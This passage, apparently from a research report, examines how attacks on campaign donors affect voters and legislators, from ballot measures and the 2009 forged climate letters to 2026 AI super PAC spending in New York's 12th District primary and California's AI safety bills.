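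As in the tobacco campaigns, a donor's financial interest probably helped the attacker most when voters didn't already know about it. Many Californians probably didn't expect a ride-hailing company to fund a climate measure, or oil companies a jobs measure. Washington voters would already have known that oil companies dislike carbon fees. In Arizona, the measure's opponents won heavily while attacking a donor who had no obvious financial stake, but they had so many other advantages that they may not have needed the attack.

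The largest fall in support that pollsters recorded coincided with an attack by a trusted messenger, but a popular messenger isn't always necessary. Schwarzenegger's approval ratings were very low when he campaigned against Proposition 23, and Pinnacle West, a company protecting its own business, paid for the attack on Steyer. Newsom's advantage was that he was a Democrat popular with other Democrats, whose votes Proposition 30 needed. Their support in PPIC's polls fell from 80% to 61% after he told them not to trust the measure.

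Even Newsom needed advertising to sway voters. He made the charge against Lyft in July, and news outlets reported it, but the measure still had 55% support in early September, down at most 8 points from the July poll. Initiatives often lose some support over that period anyway. Support fell more steeply only after he repeated the charge on television.

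## How legislators and their staff react to doubts about who is behind a campaign

Legislators usually know more than voters about who pays for campaigns, and their staff deal with sponsored campaigns all the time. They may already know about the funding behind an accusation that would surprise a voter.

### What a legislator wants to learn

A legislator who hears from an advocacy group wants to know whether voters care about the issue, whether the group's information is sound, and whether siding with the group could be politically damaging. An accusation of astroturfing affects all three judgments. Hundreds of letters are poor evidence of what voters want if a sponsor paid for them. The group may have left out inconvenient facts if its sponsor would profit from the bill. And if the accusation becomes public, a rival can use it at the next election against anyone who sided with the group.

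Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislator sees a 30% chance that many constituents care about a bill. Letters supporting it then arrive. The legislator thinks there was an 80% chance of getting such letters if many constituents care and a 20% chance if few do, so the estimate that many care rises to 63%. An opponent now claims that a paid firm would have produced the letters either way. If the legislator thinks this is as likely to be true as false, the chance of getting letters becomes 90% if many constituents care (halfway between 80% and 100%) and 60% if few do. The estimate falls to 39%:

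**chance that many voters care = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%**

If the legislator only half believes the charge, it therefore undoes almost three-quarters of the letters' effect. But even full belief only brings the estimate back to 30%, because fake letters in favour of a bill aren't evidence that voters oppose it. An attack can leave the group worse off than if it had sent no letters only if the legislator also starts to doubt the group's facts or fear being seen with it.

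### How congressional staff read letters

Legislators leave much of the judgement about who is behind a campaign to their staff. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed 101 senior congressional staffers, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors. About 80% said that constituents' opinions were extremely or very important to their advice, but the staffers were bad at estimating those opinions. They therefore depend on indirect signs such as letters.

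In an experiment within the survey, staffers imagined that their office had received letters about a bill. The researchers randomly varied how many letters there were, which side they took, how similar their wording was and who had written them.

| Who wrote the letters | Staffers who thought them very or somewhat representative of constituents |
|---|---|
| Employees of a large local company | 62% |
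| Constituents | 34% |
| Members of a nonprofit citizens' group | 29% |

More than a third of the staffers who considered letters from the nonprofit's members called them "not at all" representative, compared with about a tenth for letters from ordinary constituents. Staff apparently discount an advocacy group's letters even before anyone attacks its donors, so an accusation of astroturfing can do less damage to the letters' credibility.

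Staffers don't seem to object to sponsorship itself, since large companies increasingly organise their employees' letters to Congress. They may associate a big employer with local jobs, since staffers from areas with high unemployment were much more likely to treat employees' letters as representative. If so, an opponent might hurt a group more by showing that it has few local members than by naming its rich donor.

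These results come from groups of only 17 to 36 staffers, and the researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance. Staffers also weren't significantly more likely to say they would mention the employees' letters to their boss.

*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, finds that congressional offices record the messages they receive and also contact stakeholders to ask for their views. An office can therefore check an accusation of astroturfing. The accusation will probably do a group less harm if the local organisations that the office would phone already support the group.

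### Organised messages can still change votes

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher, tested a real email campaign on 120 state legislators in New Hampshire. A coalition for smoke-free workplaces directed its supporters' emails only to legislators Bergan had chosen at random. The emails increased support in two pivotal votes, according to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023). The essay *Writing Your Representatives* reports an effect of 20 percentage points from an average of about three emails per legislator.

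This small number of emails may have been enough because each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, because if half the legislators were in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 18 points.

Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar test on all 148 Michigan legislators, which Bergan (2015) describes in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*. A consulting firm phoned constituents, told them about an anti-bullying bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none. A target of 65 calls worked no better than a target of 22.

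An opponent could have called the Michigan campaign astroturf, since a paid firm prompted the calls. The callers were real constituents who supported the bill, but legislators might still have taken them less seriously after learning about the firm. If the charge had made legislators ignore the calls, the campaign would have lost at most the 11 or 12 points that the calls had gained. Bergan expects calls to have less effect on well-publicised or partisan issues, so a campaign on such an issue would have less to lose.

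Legislators have good reason not to be impressed by numbers alone. Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, points out that sending ten thousand emails now costs about as much as sending a hundred. In a survey of state legislators, the volume of messages made no difference on prominent issues and had a negative effect on less prominent ones. Cluverius argues that legislators now judge messages by how much they trust the source. If so, an accusation of astroturfing should hurt a group that legislators know only from its mass emails more than one they have worked with for years.

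### When legislators discount information

A group's politics may matter more to staff than its money. In *More than Mere Access* (2023), Furnas, LaPira and colleagues gave 436 congressional staffers an invented request and varied who was making it, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. Staffers were more likely to use the information, and to recommend acting on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. They also thought such a think tank's information represented their constituents' opinions. These effects seemed strongest among ideological extremists and strong partisans.

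Naming a donor may therefore matter most when it changes which side a group appears to be on. A Republican staffer who considered a group neutral might stop using its research after learning that a prominent Democratic donor paid for it, while a Democratic staffer might trust it more.

Legislators can also be wary of advocates who have little money behind them. In the first of four field experiments in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), a citizen advocate and a legislative staffer gave the same information about veterans' bills to different members of a southern state's lower house. The advocate was a disabled veteran with good contacts in the legislature, not a highly paid professional.

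Legislators cosponsored a bill 16.3% of the time without a briefing, 13.5% after a briefing from the advocate, and 26.7% after one from the staffer. The staffer had happened to brief legislators on more popular bills, and adjusting for this reduced the staffer's estimated effect from about 10 percentage points to 4. The advocate had no detectable effect. Only 24 legislators were assigned to the advocate and 29 to the staffer, so the comparison is rough.

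In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators in a northern state and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. At most 3.4% of any group did so, and the lobbyists' information made no detectable difference.

Legislators may discount anyone who is campaigning for something, since a rich donor could hardly explain their caution toward the veteran. A group whose donors are under attack might therefore do better if nonpartisan legislative staff check its findings and pass them on.

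### Whether donors cost a group meetings

It can help a group if legislators' offices know that its supporters are political donors. In Kalla and Broockman (2016), *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who wanted to attend was a constituent who had donated to political campaigns. The group described them as donors in its emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices, and as constituents in its emails to the other offices.

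| Who agreed to a meeting | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any of the office's most senior people, including those above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The top row compares only three meetings out of 127 offices with eight out of 64, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap in the bottom row could easily be due to chance.

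These offices learned about the donations from the group itself, not from an opponent. The donors were also local people who might one day give to the legislator. A distant foundation that funds an advocacy group won't do that, so naming it is unlikely to help the group in the same way.

Experiments with hypothetical requests found no advantage for donors. Furnas and colleagues found that staffers were no more willing to meet donors or lobbyists than constituents. 50CAN describes a laboratory experiment in which 69 congressional schedulers and senior staffers favoured constituents but gave no significant preference to people connected with a political action committee. Staffers have a reason to deny to a researcher that money matters, so the real meeting requests are better evidence.

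Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used a list experiment to get around this reluctance. They asked staffers how many of the people and groups on a list had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year, without asking which ones. Half the staffers saw four entries, including a business representative. The other half saw the same four plus a group that had contributed to their boss's campaign. The average count was 2.84 for the shorter list and 3.30 for the longer one, which implies that about 45% of staffers had gained a new perspective from a contributor. But with so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from none to nearly all.

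No published study appears to have used a randomised experiment to test how legislators or their staff react to attacks on a group's funders. Researchers could run one by sending a truthful memo about the funders to a random half of the offices the group is lobbying, then comparing meetings, cosponsorships and votes between the two halves. Until someone does, the best evidence comes from real cases.

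### The forged letters of 2009

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives was about to vote on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, an industry group, was paying a public relations firm to produce letters questioning the bill. That firm hired another, Bonner & Associates, where a temporary employee forged letters from local organisations. One purported to come from a closed chapter of the American Association of University Women and carried the name of an official who had died, according to The Hill's *Coal group, grassroots firm knew of forged letters before climate vote*.

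Roll Call's *Investigators find another forged climate change letter* (2009) reported that investigators had found at least 14 forged letters. Earthjustice's *Forgers Forge Ahead* names the recipients as Tom Perriello, Kathy Dahlkemper and Christopher Carney, all Democrats from competitive districts.

Grist (2009) reported that Bonner discovered the fraud around 22 June, and that a document from the coal group shows the group knew by 24 June. The House passed the bill on 26 June by 219 votes to 212. Nobody told the three members until after the vote, so the exposure can't have changed it.

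The forgeries didn't change the outcome either. Perriello voted for the bill, and Dahlkemper and Carney voted against it. If Perriello had switched, the bill would still have passed by 218 to 213. The letters might have influenced Dahlkemper or Carney, but voting against the bill was the safer choice in both their districts anyway.

Forged letters were also a tiny part of the mail. Candice Miller, a Republican from Michigan, said at a hearing that her office had received about 10,000 messages on the bill, roughly 70% of them opposed. The forgers presumably hoped that legislators would give more weight to the names of trusted local organisations than to the number of messages.

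The hearing, published as the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010), gives little sign that the scandal changed anyone's mind about the policy. Edward Markey, who co-wrote the bill and chaired the committee, linked the forgeries to a multimillion-dollar "shadow lobbying" campaign by the coal industry. The committee's senior Republican, James Sensenbrenner, condemned the fraud but emphasised that the firm had fired the employee, and he brought up a hoax by activists who had impersonated the US Chamber of Commerce. The Senate never voted on the bill, so there was no later vote for the scandal to affect.

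The people responsible for the scandal did lose money. The coal group refused to pay Bonner's $43,500 fee, and its president said that he and two other leaders had taken substantial financial penalties. The scandal may also have hurt honest campaigners. Perriello told the committee that forgeries force offices to question genuine calls and letters from both sides.

### The Philippine inquiry into Bloomberg-linked grants

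Legislators in the Philippines attacked a regulator's donors. A 2020 law had put the country's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in charge of vaping products and set the minimum age for buying them at 21. While the FDA was drafting its rules, two members of the House of Representatives called for an inquiry into its foreign grants. One of them, Deogracias Savellano, represented the tobacco-growing province of Ilocos Sur.

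At a hearing in March 2021, the FDA's head confirmed that it had accepted a grant linked to Michael Bloomberg's worldwide anti-tobacco programme but denied that the grant had influenced its rules. The question about influence was reasonable because people expect regulators, unlike advocacy groups, to be impartial.

Two months later, the House passed a bill that suited the industry better, by 192 votes to 34. It became law in July 2022 after the Senate passed its own version. The law lowered the minimum age to 18 and moved most regulation of vaping from the FDA to the trade department.

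The charge almost certainly didn't decide the House vote, since at least 79 of the bill's 192 supporters would have had to vote against the bill if the charge had never been made. The inquiry was probably more useful to members who already supported the bill, because they could cite a conflict of interest as a reason to take power away from the FDA. It may also have weakened the agency's influence on the debate, but other critics kept objecting, and the health department still urged the president to veto the bill.

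### Congressional letters to environmental groups

Legislators can also investigate a group directly. In 2018 Republican leaders of the House Natural Resources Committee wrote to four American environmental organisations about their foreign ties. They asked the Natural Resources Defense Council and the World Resources Institute about their work in China, and the Center for Biological Diversity and Earthjustice about their opposition to a US military base on the Japanese island of Okinawa.

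The letters requested documents and raised the question of whether the groups should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law covers people who do political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, organisation or individual. They must register with the Justice Department, report their income and activities, and label the material they distribute. A group that receives a foreign grant doesn't normally have to register unless the donor also directs the work.

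The groups had no legal obligation to answer the letters, which weren't subpoenas. None of the four appears to have had to register or end a programme as a result. Democrats won control of the House that November, and the committee's new leaders didn't pursue the matter. The main harms to the groups were probably lost staff time, the need for legal advice and headlines that linked them to foreign governments.

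### State bans on foreign money

State bans have forced bigger changes. Federal law prohibits foreign nationals from funding candidates, but in 2021 the Federal Election Commission decided that this prohibition didn't cover state ballot measures. Several states have since passed their own bans.

| State | Who may not fund ballot campaigns | What the law requires or threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Maine, 2023 | Foreign governments and companies in which they own at least 5% | Campaigns must refuse the money, but federal courts have blocked the law |
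| Ohio, 2024 | Foreign nationals, including permanent US residents | Fines of $10,000 or three times the amount, whichever is larger, and possible criminal charges |
| Kansas, 2025 | Foreign nationals | Donors must certify that they haven't taken more than $100,000 from foreign nationals in four years |

Kentucky and Missouri also passed bans in 2025.

Ohio's law followed years of complaints about Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire. An organisation that Wyss funds had given more than $200 million to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a Washington group that pays for progressive campaigns across the country. Wyss's organisation says it doesn't allow grantees to spend its money on election campaigns. The Sixteen Thirty Fund helped finance Ohio's 2023 abortion-rights campaign, which won almost 57% of the vote even though opponents attacked its outside money.

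The legislature passed the ban the following year, mostly along party lines. The charge of foreign influence therefore won over few Democrats, though it gave Republicans a reason to restrict campaigns they already opposed. A federal judge blocked the part that covered permanent residents, but an appeals court let the state enforce the whole law from October 2024.

Bans like these can be very popular with voters. Maine's began as a citizens' initiative after a power company owned by the province of Quebec spent millions on an earlier ballot campaign. In the vote on the ban, 86% of voters approved it.

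Kansas's certification rule restricts the use of American money as well as foreign money. Suppose an American charity raises $50 million over four years, including $150,000 (0.3%) from a Canadian donor. It can't fund a campaign on a Kansas constitutional amendment, even with money from Americans. The charity would have to turn down such donors years in advance or leave the campaign to an organisation with different funders.

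These bans apply to ballot campaigns but not to ordinary lobbying, so a group with foreign donors can still ask legislators to pass a bill, including one on AI safety. However, its opponents can attack it for taking foreign money.

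## AI money and AI safety bills under donor-source attack

In the 2026 US elections, technology companies, their executives and their investors funded much of the campaigning on both sides of the AI regulation debate, and each side attacked the other's donors.

### The two networks and their charges

Leading the Future is a super PAC that started in August 2025 and opposes rules it expects to hold back AI. Its network has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Most of its spending has gone to two other super PACs: Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and American Mission, which targets Republicans.

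The Public First network wants stricter AI rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to its central nonprofit, Public First Action, which funds three super PACs. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to a super PAC.

The two sides made their harshest charges over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Josh Vlasto, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, called Bores "bought and sold by Anthropic" and its investors, along with "a network of dark money fringe tech groups" (Nguyen 2026, *AI tried to bury this politician*). Bores's spokesperson called Leading the Future "the AI Super PAC run by Trump's megadonors", and Bores described its donors as "a handful of oligarchs determined to prevent any check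 on their power".

Both charges were partly true. Brockman had given heavily to a pro-Trump super PAC. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, so "dark money" describes it fairly, but Anthropic announced its own gifts. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money for the nonprofit could not go toward elections. This restriction weakens the claim that Anthropic bought a candidate, but less than it seems to, because a large gift for other work leaves a group free to spend the rest of its money on campaigns.

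An opponent could also have attacked either network for sending pro-Trump messages to some voters and anti-Trump messages to others. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement, while American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. A Democrat might be annoyed to learn that the people behind a friendly ad were also paying to elect Trump's supporters.

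Some critics don't distinguish between the two networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts OpenAI and Anthropic among a small group of AI donors that have together given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. This attack may be harder for AI safety advocates to answer than Vlasto's, because it comes from a group that shares their worries about the industry.

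### How much the networks spent on one primary

New York's 12th District covers the middle of Manhattan and is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June 2026 effectively decided who would go to Congress. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, beat Bores by 39.1% to 35%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores ends in a draw*.

Reports of the AI spending range from $21 million to over $29 million, mostly because they count different groups. They all put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at about $8 million. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two main networks, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* also gives about $13 million for Public First, while West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* gives about $11 million.

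Other technology donors spent another $6 million or so supporting Bores. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen created a super PAC called You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Much of the rest probably came from Dream NYC, a super PAC that began with a large donation from one Anthropic employee.

| Groups counted | Total spending |
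|---|---|
| The Leading the Future and Public First networks | $21.3 million |
| Groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic | More than $23 million |
| The main groups for and against Bores, including Larsen's | About $27.4 million |
| All AI and technology groups | More than $29 million |

On the third count, technology donors spent about $19.3 million to elect Bores, well over twice the $8.15 million they spent to defeat him. In his concession statement, Bores said that over $10 million had been spent against him, which is more than the filings show.

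### How both sides made donors the issue

Leading the Future's first ads weren't donor-source attacks. One argued that laws like New York's would create a chaotic patchwork of state rules. Another criticised Bores for working at the data company Palantir while it had a contract with the immigration authorities. Bores replied that he had quit over that work, and pointed out that a Palantir co-founder was helping to pay for the ad.

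Once Anthropic-linked groups joined in, Think Big could attack Bores's donors too. It argued that he was beholden to Anthropic and technology billionaires. It also pointed to donations from people in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry that AI could threaten human survival.

Bores's rivals made a similar charge. At a debate on 4 June, Lasher complained that Bores talked about the AI company trying to defeat him but was "not telling you the story about Anthropic" or about Larsen. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, argued that Bores's proposed rules would give technology companies too much control. During one commercial break, three of the five ads were about Bores. The first called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests, and in the second a robotic voice introduced itself as the super PAC of Trump's megadonors (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy,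 Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*).

Schlossberg also alleged astroturfing by bots and fake accounts working for Bores. Nguyen (2026), in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*, recounts that POLITICO then found at least eight new pro-Bores accounts on TikTok and Instagram, with evidence linking them to Larsen's super PAC. The super PAC declined to comment. Super PACs can't legally coordinate with a candidate, so Bores could be blamed for the accounts without having controlled them.

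A week before the vote, unions and technology workers launched the Guardrails Alliance and pledged $250,000 to support Bores. One of its founders presented the group as an alternative to another set of billionaires. This was a sensible reply to the attack on Bores's donors, but it came very late, and the pledge was about 1% of what the wealthier groups on his side had spent.

### Whether the attacks raised Bores's profile

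Many observers of the race thought Leading the Future had helped Bores, its target. Even Chris Coffey, a strategist who supported Lasher, wondered whether "the anti-Bores group was in cahoots with him", according to *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026). Izaguirre and WYSU reported that the spending seemed to have made Bores better known. (WYSU's article, which came from NPR, discloses that Anthropic supports NPR financially.) Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began.

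The polls are less clear. Each network shared its own poll from early 2026 in Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*.

| | Bores | Lasher |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's poll | 11% | 6% |
| Public First Action's poll | 20% | 19% |
| Result on 23 June | 35% | 39.1% |

Bores's rise isn't evidence that the attacks backfired, because Lasher gained more without help from either AI network. From the first poll to the result, Bores gained 24 points and Lasher 33. From the second poll, Bores gained 15 and Lasher 20. As undecided voters made up their minds, most chose one of these two experienced state legislators.

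The timing also makes it hard to credit the attacks on donors with Bores's gains. By early March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million against him, and the other side had spent about $600,000 supporting him. If Calvin is right about the single digits, Bores had gained between a few points and a dozen by then, and the donor attacks may well have helped, since most of the AI advertising was hostile to him. Later, supportive ads outnumbered hostile ones, with the groups backing Bores booking around $2 million of television time in May alone, so a gain after March could just as easily have come from those ads.

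Bores's campaign also had an internal poll in which voters who had received negative information about Bores were more inclined to vote for him. This is weak evidence of a backlash, because a campaign has an incentive to release such a finding and the voters who remembered the attacks were probably following the race more closely anyway. Leading the Future may also have sent its leaflets to people it thought were considering Bores.

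Any backlash suggests that Bores's own donor-source attack worked. Voters heard that rich technology investors with ties to Trump were trying to defeat a Democrat. This attack had most of the features that helped in earlier campaigns. The donors had an obvious financial interest, few voters would have known about them beforehand, and the ads that revealed their involvement were already in voters' letterboxes. Like soda makers' spending against soda taxes, the investors' spending also suggested that the law would have some effect.

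### Whether Anthropic's money hurt

There is little direct evidence that Bores lost because of Anthropic's money. An Emerson College poll in late May, before the debate, had him two points behind Lasher, and he lost by 4.1 points. The difference is well within the poll's margin of error, and the only new public polls in the last month used prediction market data. In *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, Moore (2026) concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances of winning.

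Still, conditions were unusually favorable for the attack. Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law, so voters who disliked Bores's donors could switch without giving up AI regulation. Neither party nor AI policy would have outweighed the donor attack in voters' decisions. Most residents also had many chances to hear the charge, since the race was expensive and the two leading rivals both repeated it.

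The gap between Bores and Lasher was small enough that the attack could have changed the result. Moving 2.1% of voters directly from Bores to Lasher would have been enough, which is slightly less than the 2.5 points estimated earlier for an attack with weeks of heavy television. If the voters who left Bores went to Schlossberg or someone else instead, the attack would have had to move about 4.1% of voters.

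But the money that drew the attack also paid for ads, texts and leaflets. Without Anthropic and its allies, Bores would have lost most of his $19.3 million in outside support and still faced $8 million of attacks. Field experiments have found that campaign contact can persuade primary voters, so this support probably won some votes. A reasonable guess is that the attack on Bores's donors lost him 1 to 4 points and that the ads they paid for gained him at least as much. On that estimate, Anthropic's money didn't lose Bores the election, but it helped him much less than $19 million usually would.

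Lasher had other advantages. The governor and the retiring representative, Jerry Nadler, had endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him through a super PAC with no other donor, so the winner had a billionaire backer too. Many voters may not have been thinking about AI at all. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war in a Manhattan race*, cites a national survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance.

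On election night, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. An attack on the donors of AI safety campaigns can therefore defeat a candidate without blocking the policies that candidate supported.

### What the POLITICO poll measured

A national poll from April 2026 seems at first to show that AI safety money is safe from attack. In *Poll*, Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026) reported the results from 2,035 American adults. Public First, the British firm that ran the survey, shares only its name with the super PAC network.

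Respondents chose between hypothetical candidates backed by different campaign groups. They were much less likely to choose a candidate backed by a group that wanted looser AI regulation than one backed by a group that wanted stricter rules for AI and technology companies. They also preferred candidates backed by a group working to protect the environment and prevent climate change.

But these match-ups described the groups by their aims. Voters can infer from a group's aim what its candidate will probably do in office, so someone who wants strict AI rules can pick the candidate who agrees with them. Two-thirds of respondents wanted lawmakers either to regulate AI strictly or to set broad principles for it, so the match-ups may largely have measured that opinion again.

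Naming a group's donor gives voters a different cue from describing the group's goals. Jobs and Democracy, Public First's super PAC for Democratic candidates, could be described as "a group that wants stricter AI rules" or "a group that Anthropic funds." The first description makes a candidate it backs sound like a critic of the industry, while the second makes the same candidate sound like the industry's friend and may lead voters to wonder why an AI company wants the rules. Think Big used the second description in Manhattan, but the POLITICO match-ups don't show how well it works.

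Voters will conclude that Leading the Future is on the industry's side whether they hear that it wants looser rules or that AI investors fund it. This makes its opponents' job easier, because they can reveal the donors, the aim or both, and each piece of information makes the other more believable.

An experiment could separate the two cues by telling respondents that a group backs a candidate, then giving them the group's aim, its main donor, both, or neither. If naming Anthropic lowered support even among people who had read that the group wanted strict rules, that would show that a popular aim doesn't protect AI safety groups from attacks on their donors. No published experiment appears to have named the funders of AI safety groups in this way.

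Only 9% of respondents said they had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association and 36% for Planned Parenthood Action Fund. The true share may be lower, because some people claim to recognise any name in a survey. Asked which groups spent the most in the midterms, 29% wrongly picked oil and gas, a larger share than picked AI and technology.

An opponent's ad would therefore need time to introduce the group. A label such as "AI super PAC" is quicker, but it applies equally to both networks.

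A later poll suggests that such a label can do damage. In October, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported that voters in important states objected more to AI money than to money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby group whose spending had become a major issue in Democratic primaries. But that dislike may matter much less once voters know the candidates' party and politics, as with corporate money in Robinson's experiment.

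### Other elections with AI money

Anthropic's money supported the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, in the March 2026 Democratic primary for North Carolina's 4th District, through Public First's Democratic super PAC, which spent more than $1 million on the race. Her challenger, county commissioner Nida Allam, made an issue of the AI money. Foushee won by about one percentage point, after beating Allam by 9 points in 2022.

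Anthropic's money may not explain the 8-point drop, because outside groups had spent heavily for Foushee in 2022 too. Other changes could also have contributed to it. Bernie Sanders backed Allam in 2026, and Democratic voters had become much more critical of Israel and of their party's leaders. The result does show that an incumbent can survive the attack. Foushee's margin was so small that the ads Public First paid for could have saved her seat or nearly lost it for her.

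Both networks have mostly backed winning candidates. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, while every candidate that Public First Action had backed except Bores had won. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission helped three Republicans win crowded primaries. The group paid for nearly half the advertising supporting one of them, Chris Gober.

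These records don't show that voters are indifferent to AI money, because the networks choose whom to support. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly back incumbents, who nearly always win. The records also don't show how often an opponent attacked the money. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

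Some candidates won while attacking AI donors. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had sponsored an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He criticised AI super PACs and technology "oligarchs" during his campaign and won a state Senate race in June. Juliana Stratton won the Democratic primary for the US Senate in Illinois by close to 100,000 votes after a cryptocurrency super PAC spent $10 million to oppose her, though she had heavy support from the state's billionaire governor.

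The general election in November was a poor test of donor-source attacks because the super PACs largely stayed out of close races. They spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's count a few days before the vote. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. If so, the fear of a donor-source attack may have changed the election more than any actual attack did, by keeping tens of millions of dollars out of competitive districts. The networks may also have preferred to spend where each dollar has more effect, such as in primaries with few voters.

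### Elon Musk in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Supreme Court race in April 2025 tested this kind of attack on a donor whom nearly everyone knew. Susan Crawford, the liberal candidate, ran against the conservative Brad Schimel. Elon Musk and groups linked to him spent more than $20 million to help Schimel, and Musk handed out two $1 million cheques at a rally. Democrats made Musk a central theme of the campaign, with the slogan "People v. Musk". Polls before the vote found that more Wisconsin voters disliked Musk than liked him.

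Crawford won by 10 points. In 2023, the liberal candidate, Janet Protasiewicz, had won a seat on the same court by 11 points in a race that did not involve Musk. Many Democrats nevertheless concluded from Crawford's win that attacking Musk had worked.

| | Liberal candidate | Conservative candidate | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 55% | 44% | 1.8 million |
| 2025 | 55% | 45% | 2.4 million |

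The attack may still have helped Crawford. Musk's money paid for ads and for efforts to get Trump supporters to vote, which should have narrowed the margin. If the money gained Schimel 3 points of vote share and the attack took 3 points away, the result would look like the one in 2023. Abortion was also a more urgent issue in 2023, so Crawford might have done worse than Protasiewicz without Musk to run against.

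Turnout is another complication, because over half a million more people voted in 2025 and both candidates received more votes than their predecessors. Anger about Musk may have brought out Democrats while Musk's own campaign brought out Republicans. A survey experiment that asks people to choose between two candidates would miss such an effect on turnout.

The comparison at least makes a very large effect unlikely, even for a donor who was far better known than any AI super PAC, was working in the Trump administration at the time, and drew attention to his own spending.

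### Charges about who funds AI safety groups

In state legislatures, opponents of AI safety bills began attacking the donors of the groups behind the bills before either super PAC network existed. Their main target was Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded many AI safety organisations, and in 2023 POLITICO reported that it was also paying for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices.

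Critics of this money said that a single billionaire had created what looked like a broad movement, which is close to a charge of astroturfing. They also accused Moskovitz of self-interest, because he had been an early investor in Anthropic and strict rules might hurt its smaller competitors. The foundation publishes its grants, so they are not secret.

Critics could also find a conflict of interest more directly tied to the legislation. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024. That July, opponents pointed out that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and might have gained customers if the bill became law. Hendrycks gave up his stake. This was a better reply than a denial because it removed the financial interest, but it also confirmed that he had had one.

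Supporters of SB 1047 used the same tactic. When the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote an article against the bill, they noted that Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent, had invested in her start-up.

### California's two bills

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose model caused serious harm. SB 53, which followed in 2025, mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and two of the three organisations that sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53.

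| Bill | Final Senate vote | Governor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | 30–9 | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | 29–8 | Signed |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | 58–1 | Signed after changes |

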